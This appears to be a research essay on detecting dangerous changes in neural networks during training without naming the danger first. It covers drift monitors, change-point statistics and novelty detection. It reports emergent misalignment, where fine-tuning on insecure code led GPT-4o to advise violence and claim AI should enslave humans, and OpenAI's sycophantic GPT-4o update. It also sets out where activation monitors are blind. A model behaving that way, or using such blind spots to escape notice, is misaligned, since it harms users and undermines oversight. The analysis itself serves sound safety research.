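# Detecting dangerous learned structure in neural networks without specifying the danger in advance

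## The question, the basic terms and the case for describing the danger first

A neural network learns by adjusting a large set of numbers until its outputs fit the examples in its training data. Developers design the training process but almost never understand the mechanisms it produces, according to *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025), a review of the field that tries to reverse-engineer trained networks. Some of what a network learns can be harmful. For example, a chatbot can start flattering its users or giving dangerous advice while its developers are training it for something else. Developers usually guard against this by first describing the fault that worries them, then building a test for it and running the test on the model.

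An alternative is to measure change itself. Researchers can use certain statistics to detect shifts in a network's internal structure during training, without any list of bad behaviours. If dangerous changes stood out in such a statistic, developers could catch faults that nobody had thought to test for. The main objection is that harmless and welcome changes show up too, and that calling any change dangerous requires some prior idea of danger. The dispute is over how detailed that idea must be and how early researchers need it.

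### The basic terms

The adjustable numbers in a network are its weights. When an input passes through, each layer computes numbers called activations, which depend on both the input and the weights. Developers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, at intervals during training. Fine-tuning is additional training of an already trained model, usually on a small, specialised data set. A transition is a comparatively rapid change in a network's internal structure or behaviour between checkpoints. Model diffing means comparing the internals or outputs of two versions of a model to find what differs.

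An evaluation tests behaviour using a set of prompts and a rule for scoring the answers. Researchers use other tools, such as probes, to examine the inside of the network. To build a probe, they label inputs for the presence of some concept, record the activations that the inputs produce, and fit a simple classifier that predicts the labels from the activations. A linear classifier corresponds to a direction in the space of activations. Sharkey and colleagues stress that probes find only concepts that researchers were already looking for. A successful probe also shows only a correlation, since the network may contain the information without using it to produce its output, a problem that Kendiukhov (2025) discusses in *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models*.

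A circuit is a group of components that together carry out one task. A well-known example is the induction head, which continues repeated patterns. If A was followed by B earlier in a text and A appears again, the circuit raises the probability that the model assigns to B. To find a circuit, researchers first pick a task and a data set on which the model performs it, so any circuit they find is for a task they had already named.

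Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) work without that step. A single neuron in a language model often responds to many unrelated things, which makes neurons a poor guide to what the model represents. An SAE is an auxiliary network that converts a vector of activations x into a longer list of features z, then reconstructs x from z. One version learns by minimising ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁, where x̂ is the reconstruction. The second term penalises active features, so only a few are nonzero for any one input. Researchers or a language model then name each feature after reading the texts that activate it. As Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) explain in *Position*, a probing task takes a concept fixed beforehand as its input, whereas an SAE can produce concepts as outputs.

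One harmful change especially relevant to this subject is what Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) call emergent misalignment, broadly harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on narrow harmful data. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 synthetic coding tasks whose answers contained security holes. They expected the model to learn only to write insecure code, which it did in more than 80% of validation cases. But it also gave misaligned answers 20% of the time to a selected set of questions unrelated to coding, such as advising violence or asserting that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave no misaligned answers to these questions.

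An alarm for such changes can miss a dangerous model or flag a safe one. Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, built an alarm from drift, the change in a model's average activations from its starting checkpoint, measured at one layer over 115 neutral prompts. In a separate evaluation, a checkpoint counted as dangerous if more than 6% of its scored responses were misaligned. By that rule, 217 of the 468 checkpoints in their held-out test runs were dangerous and 251 were safe. The false negative rate is the share of the 217 that the alarm misses, and the false positive rate is the share of the 251 that it flags. An alarm that flags everything has a false negative rate of zero and a false positive rate of 100%, so neither rate means much without the other. A common summary of both is the AUROC, the probability that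 a randomly chosen dangerous case scores higher than a randomly chosen safe one. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation.

To calculate any of these rates, someone must know which cases are dangerous. Experimenters often arrange this by deliberately training a behaviour (a "planted behaviour") into a model. They then score how well a search finds it.

### Detecting, describing and judging

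To conclude that a saved checkpoint is dangerous, someone has to detect that something changed, describe what the new structure does, and judge whether that is dangerous. Much of the confusion about unsupervised methods comes from treating these three separate steps as one.

Detection is where an unsupervised signal belongs. The term covers any measurement of change that researchers compute without labels or examples of what counts as dangerous. Such a signal still needs a reference, meaning the model, data or behaviour that they take as normal, and it needs a threshold if anyone is to act on it. Ciaperoni, Di Vece and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper on explaining why models change, give a formal definition of detection for behaviour. They fix a behaviour b, a metric B that gives each checkpoint M_t a score, and a threshold ε. A behavioural shift occurs at checkpoint t when

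|B(M_t) − B(M_{t−1})| > ε.

In their example, three successive versions of a medical assistant correctly tell users to seek urgent help 80%, 90% and 20% of the time. With ε at 50 percentage points, the drop from 90% to 20% counts as a shift. A later repair from 20% back to 90% would also count, because the definition ignores the direction of the change. Detecting a shift therefore does not show whether the behaviour got better or worse, even when the behaviour is named in advance. An unsupervised signal drops b and replaces B with some general quantity, such as the length of the drift vector.

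Follow-up is the targeted examination of whatever a signal has flagged, and its purpose is to describe the change. Sharkey and colleagues point out that a feature which is active on deceptive text may belong to a mechanism that causes the model to deceive, or to one that merely recognises deception, and that telling the two apart may be difficult. They add that a crude method which flags both can still help to catch the harmful one. Partial descriptions also mislead. Betley and colleagues also trained models on the same insecure code but had the user in each example explicitly ask for vulnerable code, for instance for teaching. These models did not show similar broad misalignment. The description "the model has learned from insecure code" is true of both sets of models, so it does not distinguish the broadly misaligned ones from the others.

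The last step is to judge whether the structure is dangerous, which depends on what the network is for as well as how it works. Even a complete account of a circuit that writes vulnerable code would not settle whether the network's owners should be alarmed. A company selling a programming assistant would want the circuit removed, while a teacher preparing security exercises might want to keep it.

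### What the 2023 agenda claimed

*Towards Developmental Interpretability*, a research agenda from July 2023, was an early and explicit proposal to watch training for transitions and ask afterwards what they mean. It grew out of a meeting between AI alignment researchers and specialists in singular learning theory, a mathematical theory of learning founded by Sumio Watanabe. In that theory, a learner can jump between qualitatively different configurations as the amount of data grows. The agenda conjectures that most of the abrupt changes researchers see during training are jumps of this kind. Its working hypothesis is that enough of a network's knowledge forms during these transitions to make them the natural unit of study.

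Its modest aim is to detect when structural changes happen, locate them in a subset of the weights, and relate them to the model's other structures. Developers could use that information to decide "when and where to look" with evaluation pipelines and interpretability tools, so safety work would take fewer resources. Ideally, developers would also intervene to prevent misaligned values or dangerous capabilities from forming, or abort training when they detected the relevant transitions. Kendiukhov also argues for acting early, and compares analysing a finished model to an autopsy.

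The two aims depend on different steps. Knowing when and where to look requires detection and location, and leaves the rest to other tools. Aborting a training run because a dangerous capability is forming requires a verdict, and the agenda does not explain how measuring structural change would produce one.

The agenda also lists other ways it could fail. Important structures might mostly form gradually, making transitions too rare to matter. Transitions might be so large that each one forces researchers to reinterpret the whole network, or so isolated that nobody can assemble them into an account of the final model. The most serious of these worries for unsupervised detection is that transitions might occur "almost constantly" in some part of the weights, with no effective way to triage them. How often they occur in real training runs is an empirical question, but triage requires a measure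 of importance, and the agenda includes none that would separate a dangerous transition from a merely large one.

In October 2023, *Announcing Timaeus* introduced an organisation to carry out this research, under an agenda that the mathematician Daniel Murfet had established. It repeated the ambitious hope that detecting, locating and understanding transitions could lead to evaluation tools that prevent dangerous capabilities. It also gave the strongest critique its founders said they knew, which was that it was unclear how common transitions are and whether they make a good target for alignment. Reviewing its work in 2024, Timaeus reported that its measurements revealed boundaries between stages of training even where the loss, the error score that training reduces, showed none, and that the methods now ran on models with billions of parameters. These results were gains in detection, but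 Timaeus wrote that its validation of the basic science did not yet establish whether the understanding would improve safety.

### The argument

The case for describing danger first runs as follows.

1. Whether a learned structure is dangerous depends on what it does, on the setting in which the model runs, and on what people want to avoid.
2. The value of an unsupervised signal depends on the model, the inputs used for the measurement and the reference. It stays the same whatever people want to avoid.
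3. Two judges who want to avoid different things can therefore reach opposite verdicts on one change while receiving the same signal.
4. Any fixed rule that converts the signal into a verdict gives both judges the same verdict, which is wrong for one of them.
5. So the signal alone cannot settle whether a change is dangerous. Something that represents what people want to avoid has to enter before the verdict.

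Let D(c, e, v) be 1 if change c is dangerous in setting e for people with aims v, and 0 otherwise, and let s(c) be the signal. If D(c, e, v₁) = 1 and D(c, e, v₂) = 0, no function f makes f(s(c)) equal to both. The 6% threshold that Nghiem and colleagues set is a real example. A checkpoint with 5% misaligned answers is safe by their rule, but a developer who tolerates at most 1% would call it dangerous, even though its weights and activations are the same.

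The claim that danger depends on the setting has wide support. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI safety is not a model property* that safety questions are meaningful only in a specified context. Their example is a phishing email, which can read like any ordinary email with a link. The malicious part is the page behind the link, which the model never sees, so a model that can write marketing emails can also write phishing emails. Safety engineers have long worked this way. In *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025) note that engineers assess a self-driving car for particular roads, speed limits and weather, and call this "downstream" safety. Work on the most advanced AI models is typically "upstream", meaning that it addresses concerns that aren't specific to one application, such as a model's ability to evade human control.

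The argument is weakest for upstream dangers, because some outcomes are bad in nearly every setting and nearly everyone agrees that they are. Narayanan and Kapoor allow exceptions, including AI-generated child sexual abuse material, and say that their case applies less strongly outside deliberate or careless misuse. *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply to them, argues that intervening on the model itself sometimes makes sense. If every actual judge agrees, the pair with opposite verdicts is hypothetical, and one rule could in principle be right for everybody. The argument then has to rest on the gap between the size of a change and its effect. Nghiem and colleagues provide some evidence for this gap, having found that benign fine-tuning can also produce substantial drift.

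Another objection is that danger is a fact whether or not anyone has written a standard. *Systems that cannot be unsafe cannot be safe*, a post on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research, argues that checking a system presupposes a standard, at least an implicit one, that the system could fail. A commenter replied that if a metal rod in a car meets a safety standard, removing the standard leaves the car exactly as safe as before. That seems right, and it is compatible with the argument. The load at which the rod breaks is a fact about the rod, but anyone who says the rod is strong enough has some load in mind. The five steps concern what a person can conclude from a measurement, and they require aims, whether or not anyone has written them down.

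The argument also leaves the timing open. Its conclusion is that people's aims enter at some point before a structure is judged dangerous, which could be after the search. The stronger claim that someone must describe the danger before the search needs a separate defence.

### Four replies

A description of the danger can be very general. A developer could specify in advance only "anything we would object to". This phrase names no behaviour, circuit or type of harm, but it still leads the two judges to different verdicts, since each objects to different things. The argument for describing the danger first therefore still holds, but the description it requires is minimal. With a description this general, the developer has no way to compute the answer. A person, or a language model given the standard as its instructions, has to examine the changed model and judge whether it contains anything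 the developer would object to.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an example. On 25 April 2025 the company released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, validated their doubts and fuelled their anger. It began to withdraw the update three days later. OpenAI's general standard for how its models should behave, the public Model Spec, already explicitly discouraged sycophancy. Staff had also discussed the danger for some time, but no deployment evaluation tracked it. The evaluations before launch generally looked good, and a small trial with users went well. Some expert testers, with a general standard in mind, noticed something the specific tests had missed and reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI launched the update anyway, partly because the testers had not identified a specific fault to weigh against the favourable results.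 Afterwards it began adding a sycophancy evaluation.

The description also does not have to precede the discovery. Betley and colleagues did not predict emergent misalignment. They saw the answers and recognised them as misaligned, and later experimenters could then test for it by name. Peng and colleagues argue that SAEs suit this kind of search, because a researcher may understand the concept of surprise without knowing beforehand that surprise predicts clicks on headlines. This is the best of the four replies, and it shows that a specific description is not needed in advance, but it has two conditions. First, the search needs either a target or a person who reads through the candidates and recognises the bad one. The headline search had a target, the number of clicks, but the counterpart in safety would be a measured harm, which is itself a description of danger. Second, the recognition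 has to come in time. If a developer hopes to abort training before a capability forms, a description written after the fact is too late unless the follow-up is quick.

The reply that novelty correlates with danger is harder to assess. For a single developer with settled aims, dangerous changes may well score higher on average than safe ones, and the argument from two judges does not rule that out. The claim is that P(dangerous | high signal) exceeds P(dangerous). Estimating either probability requires counting dangerous cases, which means labelling past changes as dangerous or safe. Nghiem and colleagues did this by scoring 624 checkpoints from 48 calibration runs for misalignment, then fitting a regression from drift to those scores. Their monitor therefore depended on the description of danger used to label the checkpoints. A correlation established with one kind of danger may also fail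 for the next, and the reason for wanting an unsupervised signal is to detect kinds that no one has named. An abrupt change does give evaluators less time to prepare, which is a reason to examine it soon, whether or not it proves dangerous.

Finally, a developer can decline to classify changes, halt training at every unexplained one and accept the false alarms. This is coherent, because halting does not assert that the change is dangerous. It rests almost entirely on the judgement that missing a danger is worse than stopping needlessly. In practice, though, a danger that builds up gradually may never produce a change large enough to trigger a halt. If unexplained changes are nearly constant, training stops for good, and the false alarms become expensive long before that. Training also cannot resume until somebody has explained the change and found the explanation acceptable, so the rule only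 postpones description and judgement.

### A ladder of specification

A prior description of danger is anything fixed before the search that defines what would count as dangerous. Such descriptions vary greatly in how specific they are, so a claim that a method does or doesn't need one is hard to assess until it's clear which kind is meant. The table lists the kinds from most to least specific, and the last row describes only what is normal.

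| What people fix before the search | Example | What follow-up still has to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Exact signature | A known trigger word: insert the word and see whether the model's answers turn harmful | Little beyond confirming the match |
| Named behaviour | The limit of 6% misaligned answers in Nghiem and colleagues | Whether that rate matters in the intended setting |
| Broad category | Evasion of human control, an upstream concern in McDermid and colleagues | Which particular behaviours belong to the category |
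| General standard | The Model Spec, as OpenAI's expert testers applied it | What the fault is, and whether it breaches the standard |
| Normal reference only | The distance of a model's average activations from those of its starting checkpoint | What the change does, and whether anyone should mind |

The argument rules out concluding that something is dangerous from a normal reference alone, which is one use of one rung. The other four rungs remain usable, including the general standard, provided that a person or an automated judge applies it. A normal reference can still serve other purposes, such as triggering a halt or choosing what to examine next. Sharkey and colleagues describe one method that uses a normal reference, mechanistic anomaly detection, which flags a model's action when the internal reasons for it are abnormal, even if nobody can say what those reasons are. They write that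 such an anomaly may be a sign of suspicious behaviour, and the argument allows no stronger conclusion from the anomaly alone.

Even that lowest rung involves some judgement about danger, because people usually choose a reference they have found acceptable. If the reference is acceptable, an identical model is acceptable in the same setting, but a model that differs may be worse, better, or different in a way nobody cares about. And if the reference already contains the harmful structure, a model that keeps it unchanged will pass the comparison.

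## Change-point detection and general-purpose statistical tests

Developers can follow up on a change in a network only if it shows up in some signal, and statistical theory describes the limits on what any one signal can reveal. This theory comes from two related fields. Change-point detection monitors a stream of measurements whose distribution may shift at an unknown time. Goodness-of-fit testing checks whether a fixed batch of data came from a stated distribution. Statisticians in both fields have developed general-purpose methods for cases where nobody knows how the data will depart from the expected distribution, as when a developer looks for unnamed faults in a network.

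### Page's cumulative sum

Change-point detection grew out of quality control in the 1920s and 1930s, according to *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a survey of the statistician Gary Lorden's work. Walter Shewhart's control charts compared only the latest measurement with a limit. In 1954 E. S. Page proposed accumulating evidence across measurements, which reveals small but lasting shifts much sooner.

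Suppose the measurements have probability density f0 before the change and f1 after it. Page's procedure, known as CUSUM, has three steps.

1. For each new measurement x_t, compute log f1(x_t)/f0(x_t). This is positive if the measurement is more probable under f1 than under f0.
2. Add the result to a running total, and reset the total to zero if it goes negative: S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + log f1(x_t)/f0(x_t)), starting from S_0 = 0.
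3. Raise the alarm when S_t reaches a threshold b.

The procedure works because the average step changes from negative to positive when the change occurs. After the change, the average step is the Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(f1,f0) = ∫ f1 log(f1/f0), which measures how far f1 departs from f0 and is positive unless the two are identical. Before the change, the average step is −KL(f0,f1), so the total stays close to zero. The reset prevents a long quiet period from building up a deficit that later evidence would have to offset.

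The first step requires f1, the distribution after the change. A record of normal operation supplies f0, but f1 has to come from somewhere else. Zabolotnii (2026), in *Generalized Stochastic Approximation of the Log-Likelihood Ratio for Robust Sequential Change-Point Detection*, studies a version that needs only certain averages under f1. The analyst can get these by stating the direction and size of the change to look for, or by estimating them from a labelled sample of an earlier incident.

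### How long detection takes

A low threshold gives quick alarms, but many of them are false. In *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021) simulated a stream whose mean shifted by a tenth of a standard deviation at observation 500, far too little to notice by eye. With a threshold of 2, CUSUM raised the alarm 60 observations after the shift. A threshold of 1 would have detected the shift sooner, but it produced a false alarm at observation 112.

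Lorden (1971), in *Procedures for Reacting to a Change in Distribution*, turned this trade-off into a mathematical problem. Let γ be the mean time between false alarms. Among all procedures that keep it at or above a chosen value, find the one with the shortest average delay in the worst case, whenever the change happens and whatever the measurements before it looked like. Lorden proved that as γ grows, the shortest possible delay approaches

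log γ / KL(f1,f0),

and that CUSUM achieves it.

If nothing has changed, the evidence accumulated from any given starting point has at most a 1/γ probability of ever reaching log γ. CUSUM is equivalent to starting a new test at every measurement and stopping as soon as one reaches log γ. Lorden showed that the mean time to a false alarm is then at least γ, so a threshold of b = log γ is high enough. After a change, the total rises by KL(f1,f0) per measurement on average, so it reaches b after about log γ / KL(f1,f0) measurements, as in the formula.

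Suppose the measurements are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the mean then moves to 1. The log ratio is x − ½, and the divergence is ½. With γ = 1000, log γ is 6.9, so the delay is about 14 observations. The formula holds in the limit of very rare false alarms, and here setting b to log γ makes the threshold higher than necessary. A threshold near 5.1 gives a mean of almost exactly 1,000 observations before a false alarm, with a delay of 10 or 11.

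Now suppose that each observation also includes a second quantity y, independent of x, and that the detector is designed to detect a shift of one standard deviation in y. For each observation, it adds y − ½ to its running total. A shift in x doesn't affect y, so the total keeps drifting down by ½ per observation and resetting to zero. The detector still raises alarms, but only at its usual false-alarm rate of about one per 1,000 observations, so it would catch the shift in x soon only by chance.

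A rough idea of f1 is often enough. If the true distribution after the change is g, the average step is

KL(g,f0) − KL(g,f1),

which is positive whenever g is closer to f1 than to f0 in this sense. For two shifts of one standard deviation that point in directions an angle θ apart, the average step is cos θ − ½, so the total climbs as long as the angle is below 60 degrees. For the same reason, a harmless change that resembles f1 raises the same alarm as the one the analyst had in mind.

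If an analyst can list the possible directions of a shift, not knowing which one is right adds only a short delay. Suppose each observation contains 1,000 independent measurements, and she runs a detector on each measurement. If each detector gives a false alarm once per million observations, the whole set gives about one per 1,000. Detecting a shift of one standard deviation in any single measurement then takes log(1,000,000)/½, or about 28 observations, twice as many as a detector aimed correctly from the start would need. However, a shift of the same total size spread evenly over all 1,000 measurements points about 88 degrees away from every listed direction, so all 1,000 detectors' running totals drift downward instead of rising toward an alarm. Covering every possible direction to within 60 degrees would take more than 10⁶⁰ detectors.

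### When the distribution after the change is unknown

The usual replacement for a known f1 is a family of candidates f_θ. The generalized likelihood ratio, as Xie and colleagues describe it, takes the best-fitting start time k and the best-fitting member of the family:

W_n = max over k, and over θ, of the sum from i = k to n of log f_θ(x_i)/f0(x_i).

If the family consists of all shifts in the mean of normal measurements with unit variance, the best θ is the average x̄ of the last m = n − k + 1 measurements, and the sum becomes m‖x̄‖²/2. This covers a mean shift in any direction. But the family doesn't include a fall in the variance with no change in the mean, and such a fall makes the statistic smaller.

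Other methods replace this assumption with a different one. A mixture detector averages over the family, using weights the analyst picks. The robust version of CUSUM in *Robust Score-Based Quickest Change Detection* (2024) uses one representative pair of densities, provided the stated families contain a suitable pair. *Sequential Change Detection under Markov Setup with Unknown Pre-change and Post-change Distributions* (2025) replaces f1 with a universal code, a compression scheme that adapts to any source in a class. The class is Markov processes, in which the next value depends on the recent past. In *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection*, Saha and Ramdas (2026) need only a single class that contains both the pre-change and post-change distributions, rather than a separate family for each. Their examples include changes in a bounded mean and in the transition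 probabilities of a Markov process.

Nonparametric detectors assume least about the distributions, but readers can easily take "nonparametric" to mean more than it does. *Nonparametric Change-Point Detection for Modern Data* (2026) distinguishes four properties, and a method can have one without having another. A nonparametric model doesn't confine the distributions to a family with finitely many parameters. The statistic of a distribution-free test behaves the same way under every no-change distribution, so one threshold works for all of them. An omnibus measure of difference is zero only when two distributions are identical. A procedure is robust to dependence if it remains valid for every process in a stated class that allows measurements to depend on one another.

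Xie and colleagues describe a popular nonparametric detector that compares the latest B measurements with blocks of reference data. It uses a kernel, a function that scores how similar two measurements are. The statistic is large when measurements resemble others from their own set more than those from the other set. With a Gaussian kernel, the underlying measure is omnibus, meaning that enough data would reveal any difference. With limited data, detection depends heavily on the kernel's width and the block size B, because differences much finer than the width barely alter the similarity scores, and a block much longer than a brief disturbance dilutes it.

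Zabolotnii gives a case where no amount of data would help his detector find a change. The detector measures change through a "dictionary", a list of features fixed in advance. Suppose the distribution is symmetric about zero before and after the change, and the dictionary contains only odd powers, such as x, x³ and x⁵. Each feature has an average of zero throughout, so the detector can't detect even a tenfold increase in variance, and adding more odd powers doesn't help. Adding a single even power, such as x², would reveal the increase.

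Earlier versions of his paper reported excellent results on public data, but the scoring code had counted runs with no alarm as detections. When he corrected this, the detection rate on SKAB, a set of industrial sensor recordings, fell from 100% to 2%. He also found that the code clipped every feature to a fixed range, which turned the whole dictionary into a constant on data measured on a different scale. As a result, the detector could not raise an alarm at any threshold in 60% of the trials on one data set.

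### Janssen's theorem

No general-purpose test can avoid such gaps, as Janssen (2000) proved in *Global Power Functions of Goodness of Fit Tests*. The power of a test is the probability that it detects a given departure. For a test with false positive rate α, any maximum departure size K (measured in standard errors) and any tolerance ε > 0, there is a finite-dimensional space V such that the power is within ε of α for every departure perpendicular to V and no larger than K. In those directions, the test is hardly more likely to raise an alarm than if there were no departure. There are infinitely many such directions, because a nonparametric problem allows infinitely many independent kinds of departure. V depends on the test, so choosing a test means choosing which departures it can detect.

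The proof works like a budget. A test's outcome is either alarm or no alarm, so its variance when nothing has changed is at most α(1 − α). Extra power along one direction uses up part of that variance, and perpendicular directions use separate parts. If p_i is the power along direction i for a shift of size at most K, then

Σ (p_i − α)² ≤ α(1 − α)(e^{K²} − 1).

With α = 5% and K = 2, the right-hand side is about 2.5, so no test can reach 50% power along more than 12 perpendicular directions for shifts of up to two standard errors. This bound also holds in finite dimensions, so it applies to a network's finitely many activations, whereas the statement about infinitely many directions does not. The bound loosens quickly as the shift grows. At three standard errors it allows 50% power along 1,900 directions, so a direct calculation is more informative for shifts of that size.

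This is consistent with the fact that many general-purpose tests detect any fixed departure given enough data. More data shrink the standard error, so the size of the departure measured in standard errors grows and at some point exceeds K. The theorem concerns departures close to the smallest size detectable with the available data.

Inglot and Ledwina (1996), in *Asymptotic Optimality of Data-Driven Neyman's Tests for Uniformity*, review evidence that the two most popular goodness-of-fit tests, Kolmogorov–Smirnov and Cramér–von Mises, detect only a few kinds of departure from the hypothesized distribution at moderate sample sizes. Janssen notes that Kolmogorov–Smirnov is most sensitive to a shift in the median. By contrast, *Goodness-of-fit tests via phi-divergences* describes a family of tests that work best when the departure is in the tails and may fail when it is in the middle.

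Inglot and Ledwina also studied a possible solution, an adaptive test that uses the data to decide how many directions to examine. They proved that it is asymptotically as efficient as the best aimed test against departures in many different directions. Janssen answered that this holds for departures that shrink slowly enough as the sample grows to become large in standard errors. For departures that stay at a fixed number of standard errors, the adaptive test ends up examining a single direction and has almost no power in the others. Both results are correct, and a developer who can collect enough data should prefer the adaptive test. Janssen still thought such tests worthwhile, and advised statisticians to learn the "preferences" of their tests and to choose among them using knowledge of the experiment.

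### One direction among 1,000

Suppose exactly one of 1,000 independent averages, each with a standard error of 1, has shifted by 3. A one-sided test of that average at the 5% level raises an alarm above 1.645. Its power is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds 1.645 − 3 = −1.355, which is 91%. If the analyst knows which average to test but not the sign of the shift, a two-sided test has 85% power.

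The chi-square test squares all 1,000 averages and adds them up. With no change, the sum has mean 1,000 and standard deviation √2000, or about 45, and the 5% threshold is about 1,075. The shift adds 3² = 9 to the mean, only a fifth of a standard deviation, so the power is 7.5%. To reach 91% power, the test needs a shift of about 12 standard errors, which means it needs about 16 times as much data as the aimed test to detect a shift of the same size.

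A compromise is to test all 1,000 averages separately, with a threshold of about 4.06 in either direction to keep the overall false positive rate at 5%. The table gives the power of the three tests for shifts with a total size of three standard errors.

| Test at the 5% level | Shift in the first average | Shift in another average | Shift spread evenly over all 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-sided test of the first average | 91% | 5% | 6% |
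| 1,000 separate tests | 19% | 19% | 5% |
| Overall chi-square test | 7.5% | 7.5% | 7.5% |

No other test improves on the bottom row for every direction of shift. If the direction is completely random, the most powerful test is the chi-square test, which depends only on the length of the data vector. Every other test with the same false positive rate therefore has an average power of at most 7.5% over all directions.

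### Assumptions about form and descriptions of danger

These results show that every detector depends on assumptions. Its designer chooses, knowingly or not, which kinds of change it will detect early, and with limited data no choice works well for all of them. The same applies to the reference measures used in novelty detection.

The results do not show that the assumptions have to describe danger. For CUSUM, "the mean of the seventh measurement rises by one standard deviation" fully describes f1 without mentioning harm. Janssen's theorem concerns directions in a mathematical space and holds whether or not the departures are harmful. An analyst could choose the directions from knowledge of the system, for instance that its changes tend to be abrupt or confined to a few components. That knowledge is a prior about the form of the changes, but the argument that danger must be described in advance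 requires a prior about what people want to avoid, and the theorem does not show that such a prior is needed.

The theorem weakens the hope that dangerous changes will stand out. They will do so early only if they happen to take a form the detector is sensitive to. A developer can design the detector without reference to danger, but needs examples of dangerous changes, or a theory of how they arise, to show that they take such a form. Zabolotnii's two sources for the missing averages differ in whether they bring danger into the design. An analyst can state a direction and size without knowing anything about harm, but using a labelled incident builds an example of the danger into the detector.

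### Metric, layer and checkpoint spacing

Someone who monitors a network makes these choices by selecting the metric, the layer and the checkpoints. The drift alarm of Nghiem and colleagues relies on average activations, so it can't detect a change that makes activations vary more from prompt to prompt without changing their mean, for the same reason that odd powers can't detect a change in variance. The length of the drift vector weights movement in every direction equally, much as the chi-square test does, so ordinary movement in other directions can hide a small but important movement in one.

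A developer can avoid that problem by projecting the drift onto a few chosen directions. Taking a direction from a probe for deception requires a description of danger, while using directions along which activations barely moved in earlier, uneventful training runs requires only a description of what is normal. Either choice makes the alarm more sensitive to some changes and less sensitive to others.

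The choice of layer can make a test miss whole classes of change. On a fixed text, the activations at a given layer depend only on the weights up to that layer, so they stay exactly the same if training alters only later layers. Measuring at the last layer avoids this problem, but the test still covers only the texts the developer included.

Checkpoint spacing determines the time scale of the changes a test can detect. Ciaperoni and colleagues define a behavioural shift by comparing each checkpoint with the one before it, so their definition has the same weakness as a Shewhart chart. If the rate of some behaviour rises from 0% to 60% in twelve steps of 5 percentage points, no step exceeds their example threshold of 50 points. If only the first and last of those checkpoints are kept, the same rise counts as a shift. But with wide spacing, a structure can form and dissolve between two checkpoints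 without appearing in either.

CUSUM would add up the twelve small steps, but its basic form assumes independent measurements and a fixed f0. A training run violates both assumptions, because each checkpoint starts from the previous one and the weights keep changing. Xie and colleagues give a version for dependent data that replaces f0 and f1 with distributions conditional on all earlier measurements. To use it, a developer would need a model of how the measurements normally evolve over a run, presumably fitted to earlier runs, and a family of departures from that model.

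The delay also depends on how often checkpoints are saved. If a developer saves one every 1,000 training steps, the 14 observations in the earlier example take 14,000 steps. Saving ten times as often would cut that to 1,400 steps if the noise in successive measurements were independent. But neighbouring checkpoints have nearly identical weights, so the actual reduction is likely to be smaller.

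## Novelty detection and open-set recognition

Novelty detection judges items one at a time instead of monitoring a stream. An engineer fits a model to examples of normal operation, such as vibration recordings from healthy jet engines, and flags any new item that fits the model badly. Open-set recognition starts from several labelled classes. For example, a program that has learned ten species of fish must name the species in each new photograph or reject the photograph as showing none of the ten.

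A novelty detector needs no labels within the normal data and classifies each input only as normal or novel. An open-set recogniser needs a label for every training example, and it can also mistake one known class for another. In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) treat both as forms of out-of-distribution detection, with one known class in novelty detection and several in open-set recognition. Neither task requires training examples of the unknown, which makes both attractive for finding faults that nobody has named.

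### The reference measure

*A Classification Framework for Anomaly Detection* (Steinwart, Hush and Scovel, 2005) showed that flagging whatever is rare requires an assumption about the anomalies, even though it seems to require only normal data.

Let Q be the distribution of normal data, and let h be its density relative to a second distribution μ, called the reference measure, which the analyst chooses. A point x counts as anomalous if h(x) ≤ ρ, where ρ is a threshold. Changing μ changes h, so the definition of an anomaly depends on both μ and ρ. Many popular methods, including Gaussian mixtures and nearest-neighbour density estimates, implicitly use a uniform μ, so they measure density as probability per unit of volume.

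The framework turns this definition into an ordinary classification problem.

1. Label every normal example +1.
2. Draw artificial examples from μ and label them −1.
3. Give the normal examples a total weight of s = 1/(1 + ρ) and the artificial ones the remaining 1 − s.
4. Train a classifier to separate the two sets.

For an item x, the probability of the label +1 is s·h(x) / (s·h(x) + 1 − s). This exceeds one half exactly when h(x) > (1 − s)/s = ρ, so the ideal classifier rejects exactly the items that are anomalous under the definition. With ρ = 0.1, the normal examples have ten times the weight of the artificial ones.

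The classifier's error rate is

[Q(flagged) + ρ·μ(accepted)] / (1 + ρ).

The first term is the false positive rate on normal data, and the second is ρ times the share of artificial anomalies that the detector misses. An analyst can estimate both without any real anomalies. Steinwart and colleagues wanted this score because analysts had no reliable way to compare detectors on test data. They proved that the region a detector accepts converges to the correct one as its error rate approaches the lowest possible value.

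Unsupervised detection of this kind is therefore supervised classification against an assumed distribution of anomalies, μ. In Page's CUSUM, the post-change distribution f1 plays the role of μ. A good score shows that the detector catches items drawn from μ. If the real faults lie where normal data are dense, the detector misses most of them with no drop in its score.

Methods often introduce the assumption through a practical detail. *Beyond a Single Signal* (2026) presents a detector for "unknown unknowns" that combines several signals of abnormality. It uses a synthetic set of out-of-distribution inputs to determine whether high or low values of each signal are suspicious. Like μ, this set does not have to describe harm.

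### Rarity depends on the coordinates

A uniform distribution looks like a neutral choice, but a distribution that is uniform in one set of coordinates is not uniform in another. If z is an invertible function of x, the densities are related by

p_Z(z) = p_X(x) / |dz/dx|,

so stretching a region lowers its density and squeezing it raises the density. Suppose a measurement x is always positive and has density e^(−x), and an analyst decides to record z = log x instead. No information is lost, because anyone can recover x from z. Since dz/dx = 1/x, the density of z is x·e^(−x).

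| Measurement x | Density on the original scale | Density on the log scale |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.990 | 0.0099 |
| 3 | 0.050 | 0.149 |

The value 3 looks about 20 times rarer than 0.01 on the original scale, but 0.01 looks about 15 times rarer than 3 on the log scale. A threshold set between their two densities would flag 3 on the original scale and 0.01 on the log scale, even though the densities are exactly right on both.

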